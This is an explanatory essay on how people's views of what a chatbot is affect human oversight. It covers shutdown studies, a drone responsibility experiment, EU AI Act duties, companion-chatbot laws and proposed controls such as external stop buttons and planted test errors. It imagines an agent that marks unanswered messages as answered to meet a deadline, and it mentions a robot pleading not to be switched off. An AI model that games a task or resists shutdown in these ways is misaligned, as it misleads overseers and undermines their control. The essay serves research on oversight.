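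About a fifth of the protest posts that made a demand opposed changes to how GPT-4o behaved while it was still running, including new safety restrictions. People who readily train an unfamiliar AI to be fair may therefore resist a company's changes to one they know.

The episode also shows that attachment can obstruct a shutdown even if nobody believes the model has feelings. OpenAI's staff had the power to switch GPT-4o off, and they reversed their decision to do so within days. Bringing back an ordinary product was a reasonable response to customers, but the same pressure would be more worrying if a company were withdrawing a model because it was dangerous.

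### Measuring belief and correction in the same people

No experiment seems to have measured both what kind of thing people take a chatbot to be and how readily they correct it. Studies of robots come closer. The Robovie study recorded both for each child, but the only mistake was about the color of some shoes. Oberlender and Erel asked how lifelike the arm seemed but gave the students no real choice about switching it off. Horstmann and colleagues had participants rate how alive Nao seemed but did not analyse the answers. Somebody could use their published data to check whether the people who left Nao on had rated it as more alive, but with only 14 such people, the check would find only a strong link.

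A better experiment could pay people for accuracy in checking 40 drafts from a pharmacy's chatbot, eight of which contain a serious error. Half of the participants would first read that the chatbot is a program for predicting words, and the other half that it is a companion. The chatbot would be friendly with half of each group and impersonal with the rest. Everyone would see the same errors. Further groups could check the same drafts attributed to a human trainee or to an ordinary form-filling program.

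Participants would say whether the chatbot was a person, a tool, something in between or something else entirely, and how sure they were. They would also say whether it could think or feel. Half would answer before the task and half afterwards, in case the questions changed how people treated the chatbot.

During the task, the researchers would record separately whether people told the chatbot about an error, changed the draft, marked it for retraining, and followed their instructions to switch the chatbot off after a third serious error. For half of them, the chatbot would ask to continue. Afterwards, everyone would go through the drafts again without the chatbot and mark the errors they had noticed the first time. Memory is imperfect, but this would help distinguish people who had noticed an error but kept quiet from people who had missed it.

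If people's willingness to correct a chatbot depends on what kind of thing they think it is, describing it differently should change both what they think it is and how often they correct it. If people respond directly to a friendly manner, as Nass and Macrine would expect, friendliness should reduce corrections even among people who agree on what the chatbot is.

The experiment would need to be large, because an effect that works through classification is the product of two others:

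effect of description on correcting = (its effect on classification) × (effect of classification on correcting)

Suppose the description shifts classification by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of classification changes correcting by 0.2. The result is a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is:

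people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*² = 16 ÷ 0.1² = 1,600

That is far more people than the 38 who switched off iCat or the 85 who met Nao. But detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which would worry a hospital much more, would take only about 100 people per group.

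## Designing human oversight around how people classify AI

Hospitals and other employers can't wait for an experiment with thousands of participants before deciding how staff should supervise a chatbot. They can start with the overseer's tasks, which are to know the system's limits, watch it, notice its errors, intervene, and answer for the result. A misleading idea of what the system is could interfere with each task in a different way.

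### Tools, colleagues and beings with feelings

Suppose the nurse's chatbot becomes an agent, meaning it carries out tasks as well as writing text. It answers routine messages, books appointments and leaves the harder replies for her to check. She might think of it as a tool, a colleague or a being with feelings. The table lists mistakes that each view could encourage.

| Task | As a tool | As a colleague | As a feeling being |
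|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing its limits | She doesn't expect it to pursue a task in unintended ways | She assumes it knows what it doesn't know | She assumes it cares about the patients |
| Watching it | She stops looking after a month without problems | She waits for it to say when it is unsure | She feels that reading its logs is prying |
| Noticing an error | She looks for breakdowns, not fluent mistakes | She gives an odd answer a charitable reading | She excuses the error as a bad day |
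| Intervening | She assumes it will stop cleanly in the middle of a task | She finds it rude to overrule it | She thinks a stop would wrong it |
| Answering for the result | She takes all the blame, even for faults she couldn't have seen | She shares the blame with it | She hides its errors to spare it retraining |

All fifteen entries are inferences. The first, that thinking of an AI as a tool can lead people to miss its failures, may be the least obvious because calling it a tool sounds cautious. If a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of unanswered messages by Friday, it might mark them all as answered without replying. Someone who thought of the agent as a tool would check whether it was working, and would take the empty inbox as a sign that it was.

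Experiments have tested parts of a few of these links. In Chen and colleagues' study, a video presenting language models as companions made the models seem more capable but did not make people agree with one more often. A video presenting them as machines made people warier of contradictions, which is some evidence against the worry that thinking of a chatbot as a machine makes people less observant. But a wrong dose in a fluent answer is harder to spot than a contradiction.

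The shutdown experiments did not link people's decisions to how they classified the robot, and none of the studies described so far tested whether classification affects how closely people watch a system over weeks or months.

### Who feels responsible for a crash

The closest evidence on accountability for the result comes from a drone experiment. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI restricting an overseer's options affects her sense of responsibility.

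Researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that was flying itself. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

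A simulated AI determined how many of the six actions a participant could choose. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups, the AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for that crash.

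People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. The latter three groups did not differ significantly, so having a choice at all seemed to matter more than the number of options.

The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everybody's answers together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Its result, *H*, converts into the share of the variation in ranks that the number of available actions accounts for:

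share of variation = *H* ÷ (participants − 1)

For people's own responsibility, this is 98.87 ÷ 273, or about 36%.

| What the researchers measured | *H* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Sense of having caused it or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Sense of understanding it or having been able to foresee it | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
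| Correct decisions on the first nine flights | 128.88 | 47% |
| Time taken to decide | 28.79 | 11% |

According to the summary of *Don't blame me*, judgments about the AI and its developer did not change between groups. The detailed results show a significant difference in the AI's responsibility between the groups with one and six actions, but the effect was small, explaining 4% of the variation. The developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. So when people had no real choice, they felt less responsible but did not clearly assign that responsibility to anyone else.

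People with one available action also made better and faster decisions, which is unsurprising, since they only had to click the action the AI had left. Decisions were not significantly better with two or four available actions than with six. The only restriction that improved safety therefore left the overseer with almost nothing to contribute, and Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human in such a case.

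People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. The last crash was unavoidable, yet people with six available actions felt responsible for it, even though none of those actions could have prevented it. An employer could exploit this by giving staff a choice that makes no difference, so that they feel responsible for accidents they could not prevent. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

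They also conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because participants held it about as responsible as its developer. If so, people may share blame with an AI as they would with a colleague. But the questionnaire asked whether "the system was responsible for the crash", which could mean only that the system caused it, as when people say a worn tyre was responsible for a crash. The experiment also did not vary the description of the AI or ask participants what kind of thing they thought it was. Researchers could test whether people's classification of an AI affects how they assign blame by introducing the same software to some people as a co-pilot and to others as a safety filter.

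The participants were also novices watching a simulation in which nobody could get hurt. A professional who could lose her license might feel responsible even if all she could do was press one button.

### What European law requires for overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Companies must provide these systems in a way that enables overseers to do the following:

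- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list covers the overseer's first four tasks fairly well but omits answering for the result. It also requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and the nurse could be aware of it and still approve a wrong dose.

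*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs, whereas Article 14 refers to reliance. Inspectors could measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they would have to give overseers some wrong outputs and count how many they followed. The second test is safer because, as Colombatto and colleagues found, what people say about trust can differ from what they do.

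The law is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. But if both think of the system as a machine that doesn't make mistakes, they may accept the same false matches, and close to 10% could get through.

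None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, that law came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

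The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management. A hospital designing an oversight system today knows the law's aims but has no official standard for meeting them.

### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 of the same law has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies must design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

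The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on this article that the notice should help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. A notice that only identifies a machine seems poorly suited to this aim. Most adults who use chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, and the notice doesn't tell them which answers are wrong.

The guidelines also treat it as obvious that a system is an AI when only trained health professionals use it to support diagnosis, or when trained staff use an internal assistant. Those exceptions are sensible, but they mean that many workplace overseers need not be told they are dealing with an AI.

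The rules on agents could help overseers more. The European Commission wants an agent to identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as authorization and reporting, including when it relies on another AI's output. The nurse presumably knows that her agent is an AI, but she may not know that the "second opinion" it obtained on a dose also came from one.

Her patients' right to a notice also depends on her review. The company must tell patients that an AI wrote a message if the agent replies directly, but not if she properly reviews the draft and sends it herself. This exception is based on the assumption that she does more than glance at the draft.

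Several governments have gone further for companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do this at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening would see one notice a night.

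The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. According to LexBlog, the New York law took effect on 5 November 2025 and the Californian law on 1 January 2026. In the EU, the Commission considers a single notice enough in most cases, but expects periodic reminders for AI companions and for vulnerable users such as children.

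In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores justifies the reminders by saying that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts this. Whether it does is still an open question.

China has regulated emotional AI companions since 15 July 2026. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that companies must detect users' distress and limit addictive use, but that work assistants are exempt. California likewise exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or a business's operations. It also exempts smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, although some children in the studies of voice assistants thought their speaker could be sad.

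These exemptions work best if people use different systems for work and companionship. But a nurse might use the same chatbot to draft replies at work and talk about her divorce at home. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations led people to see a chatbot as slightly more of a friend. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes people less critical of the chatbot when they use it for work.

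### Rules for the model, and models as insiders

Companies can also change how a model behaves when people try to control it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

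If the code works, it could make the overseer's job easier. A model that fails a task rather than breaking a rule should be less likely to mark unanswered messages as answered, and a model that accepts shutdown presumably won't plead to stay on the way Nao did. But if developers train a model not to object, the absence of objections is poor evidence of whether it has any interests.

A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies treat AI models as insider risks. An insider risk is a danger from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who leaks data or falls for a scam. Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not it is malicious.

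*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven rules that Nadella set out, including that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He recommends the precautions that companies already take with powerful employees, such as limiting what they can access and logging what they do. These controls must sit outside the model, where it can't tamper with them. He says companies can use models to check each other, but may then end up with "nested black boxes".

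Comparing AI to an insider corrects the main weakness of thinking of it as a tool, because people know that an insider can do something nobody intended. It also makes oversight depend less on what the overseer thinks of the AI. An agent without permission to change prescriptions can't change one, however much the nurse likes the agent.

But an insider is usually a colleague, so the comparison could also encourage politeness and shared blame. Nadella rejects shared blame, arguing that companies can't outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf. The comparison can also mislead because a thousand copies of a model may all make the same mistake at once, while employees usually make mistakes one at a time.

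### Three positions on how AI should appear

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks AI should look and behave like something made for people to use. In a 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI", he argued that companies should not build systems that show convincing signs of an inner life, because many people would believe those signs and start campaigning for the systems' rights. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes his related plan to build very capable AI that stays subordinate and controllable.

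Experiments give this position some support. People who talked to Kirk and colleagues' colder chatbots were less inclined to believe that AI is conscious, and Kadambi and colleagues found that trust depended mainly on competence. But neither result shows that people oversee colder chatbots better.

*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of human-like chatbots and found that proposals for governing them had outpaced the evidence. The studies neither defined nor tested techniques for making chatbots less human-like. The review also suggests a milder version of Suleyman's position, in which ordinary conversational language may be acceptable if it just makes a system easier to use, but imitating expertise, empathy or a role such as therapist is riskier.

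The best objection to a tool-like appearance is that it could hide what an agent can do. An agent that looks like a plain grey form, with no name or voice, can still send 500 emails by a route nobody expected. If a nurse watches it less because it looks like a form, the design has made oversight worse.

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue that an artificial system should provoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status. A system that can't suffer should not beg for its life, because people might make needless sacrifices for it. If a system could suffer, it should not look like a toaster, because people might harm it without considering its welfare.

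Designing chatbots to prompt reactions that fit their moral status is a policy that applies whatever the truth about machine consciousness turns out to be. But nobody knows the moral status of current chatbots, so designers can't tell which reactions would fit, and a company could choose whichever answer suited its sales. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognize this uncertainty, and designers could at least avoid encouraging either extreme. An overseer also needs to know how reliable the system is, and she can't infer that from its moral status, because a chatbot that deserved moral concern could still get medication doses wrong.

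Another option is to teach people that conversational AI is a distinct category and what to expect of it. A short course might explain that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong, that it can reach a goal in a way nobody intended, that copies of it can share a fault, and that an authorized person is allowed to stop it without discussion. People would not need to have such a category already.

The experiments on explanation, with children who met Nao and adults who watched the machine video, are mildly encouraging.

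The strongest objection is that a category helps people predict things only if its members are alike, and AI systems differ greatly and keep changing. Accurate expectations of a system matter more for oversight than how people classify AI. A nurse who learned in 2023 that chatbots are bad at arithmetic would now have a misleading rule. Her employer could instead teach her what to expect from the system she uses and update the lesson when the system changes. She could learn this just as well without believing that AI is a new kind of thing.

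### Measures and the evidence for them

Employers can take several practical steps without first deciding which of these positions is right. The grades in the table are judgments of the evidence for each step. "Fair" means a related experiment supports the step, and "weak" means the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. No step is graded "good", which would require an experiment showing that overseers of conversational AI catch or correct more errors.

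| Measure | Most relevant evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer a real choice | People felt less responsible for the drone's crash when they had only one available action | Fair for responsibility, weak for accuracy |
| Show reliability by task | Without feedback, people could hardly tell ChatGPT's right advice from its wrong advice | Fair for the need, weak for the remedy |
| Make stopping routine | Everyone obeyed an instruction to stop iCat, while some declined an invitation to stop Nao | Weak to fair |
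| Make stopping reversible | Everyone stopped iCat even though this supposedly erased it | Weak |
| Separate the oversight screen from the chat | People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT rejected its advice about as often when they could do so silently | Weak |
| Rehearse disagreement | Three small pilots of group exercises | Weak |

Overseers need time and information, as well as several options, to have a real choice. The drone's overseers had seven seconds, which is too little time to investigate anything. A hospital could let the nurse hold a draft until she has checked the patient's record, and could state in writing which errors she is responsible for and which the supplier is. If she can only approve what the system has already decided, the hospital should not count her as a safeguard.

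Reliability figures should be specific to the task, because an overall average can mislead. Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 replies, of which 900 are about appointments and 100 are about doses. It gets 99% of the first group and 90% of the second right, so its overall accuracy is:

(0.99 × 900 + 0.90 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 98.1%

A nurse who saw only this figure would expect about two errors among the dose drafts, but there are ten. Dose drafts are only a tenth of the drafts but contain more than half of the errors, so she should spend much more of her time checking them. The hospital would have to keep measuring both figures, since an update to the chatbot could suddenly change them.

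The case for reversible stops comes more from arithmetic than from psychology. If a stop costs *c* whether or not anything is wrong, and letting a faulty system continue costs *h*, stopping is worthwhile when:

chance of a fault > *c* ÷ *h*

If restarting the agent takes a day and costs €500, and a fault would cost €5,000, the nurse should stop it once she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a fault. If she can resume it in ten minutes at a cost of €50, the threshold falls to 1%. A reversible stop might also be easier for someone who thinks the system has feelings. But staff may restart a system too soon, so a second person could decide when it resumes.

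To make stopping the agent routine, a hospital could hold a short weekly drill in which a different member of staff halts it each time and the team works without it. The drill would also show whether the agent stops in a safe state or leaves, for example, forty patients with partly booked appointments. Staff instructions should specify when an overseer is required to stop the system, as well as when she is allowed to. The contrast between the iCat and Nao experiments suggests that the difference between requiring and allowing could matter.

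A separate oversight screen could show each draft beside the patient's record, highlighting the dose and leaving out the chatbot's name, greeting and expressions of concern. The buttons for rejecting a draft and stopping the agent would run on software separate from the chatbot, which would also meet Nadella's requirement that controls sit outside the model. The nurse could then reject a draft without having to tell the chatbot it was wrong.

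The drawback is that the nurse couldn't ask the chatbot why it chose a dose unless she opened the chat separately. A hospital could test the idea cheaply by giving nurses using each kind of screen the same drafts, with the same errors.

The nearest example of rehearsing disagreement is in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025), which describes group exercises with a company, a team of researchers and a class of students. Each participant wrote down the risks of an AI system, chose the one that seemed most serious and recommended a way to reduce it. They then took turns reading their notes aloud while the others listened without commenting. This gives quieter people a chance to object before the group settles on a view. The pilots tested whether such exercises are practical but did not measure whether participants later overrule an AI more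 often.

Practice on real work might help more. Airport security scanners sometimes insert false images of weapons to keep screeners alert, and a hospital could similarly add drafts with known errors to the nurse's queue, as long as the software kept them from reaching patients. The nurse should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. She may need more time or better information if she misses the errors, or practice in rejecting drafts if she notices them but says nothing.
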